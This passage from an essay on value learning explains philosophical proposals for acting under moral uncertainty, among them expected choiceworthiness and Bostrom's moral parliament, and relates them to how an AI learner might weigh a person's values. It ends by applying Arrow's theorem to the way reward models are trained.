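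A reversible choice is useful when the answer will come later. The committee member could ask to delay the vote until someone has gathered evidence about adult siblings, or she could support keeping the ban while asking prosecutors to leave consenting adults alone. Waiting can do harm, though, since a couple convicted in the meantime cannot get back the year they lose. Legalisation may also be harder to reverse than it looks. If the ban protects families from a danger that takes a generation to appear, nobody will know in time that they should restore it.

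Even when the learner has found the cause, it may be unclear what to do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke or do what he would want if he knew the facts. When the person is available, the obvious first step is to tell him the facts and let him decide. A learner should treat Hanna the same way if it has good evidence that her fears for Julie and Mark are mistaken, though it should not assume that she believes the evidence just because she has stopped arguing.

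### Proposals for acting under moral uncertainty

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is true. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare the main proposals using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy a pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare counts, which permits only the pie. She gives 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine, and 10% to a view that counts all animals, which permits only the curry. The remaining 20% goes to an absolute rule against pork, which permits the linguine or the curry.

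Under *My Favourite Theory*, Kira acts on the view she thinks most likely and orders the pie. The result depends on how finely she divides the views. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, but splits that equally among ten versions of it at 9% each, would have to follow a rival view that she thinks only 10% likely. A learner could make the same mistake with Rosa. If it listed the sanctity of the family, God's will and the rule itself as separate terminal values, the error reading might become the most likely single explanation even though the terminal-value readings were more likely in total.

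*My Favourite Option* avoids this by choosing the act most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. But it ignores how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an act that slightly benefits one human but massively harms animals that you think are 49% likely to matter morally. Both proposals would allow the act, which seems reckless.

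The most widely defended proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Kira would score how good or bad each dinner is on each view, weight the scores by how probable she thinks each view is, and probably order the curry. The main difficulty is that the views have no common scale, so nobody knows how many units of lost pleasure equal one broken rule against pork. Some philosophers would give every theory the same spread of scores, but measuring that spread requires weighting infinitely many acts, and any choice of weights looks arbitrary.

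This difficulty is smaller for a learner that represents a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "common ground" approach, which uses something the rival views share as the unit of measurement. All four readings can share the same estimate of how much the committee member minds a police investigation into an innocent family, so the learner can use such investigations as the unit for measuring the rule's weight.

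Expected choiceworthiness can also be fanatical, meaning that a very unlikely view can determine the decision if the stakes are enormous according to that view. If the learner gives even a 1% probability to incest being infinitely bad by someone's values, that possibility will outweigh everything else. People with protected values do make such claims, but they usually accept small risks of violating those values, so the learner has good reason to treat the badness as large but finite.

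Newberry and Ord prefer a *moral parliament*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain as though the decision will be made by a lottery weighted by votes, which gives even large parties a reason to bargain with small ones. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Kira's delegates would probably agree on the curry. In the committee member's case, delegates for the rule and for personal freedom might agree to keep the ban without prosecuting consenting adults.

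The parliament can reach inconsistent decisions, however. If the rankings of three equal parties form a cycle, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Settling a lifetime's decisions in one vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord admit that they have not fully specified how the parliament would work.

Other philosophers, known as *externalists*, reject the whole project because they hold that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on your beliefs about them. Their critics reply that the true principles are hard to discover and people still have to decide. Externalism helps a value learner even less, since the learner's task is to find out what a particular person values.

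A learner with many people to consider has to compare one person's stakes with another's, and there may be no common scale for doing so. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats the similar problem of combining moral theories as one of voting, and notes that, by Arrow's theorem, no deterministic voting system except a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and rank two options independently of the other options. The Borda count fails to meet the second condition. Standard reward-model training in effect uses the Borda count, so the model may rank a condemnation of Julie and Mark above or below an acquittal depending on which other answers the raters saw.
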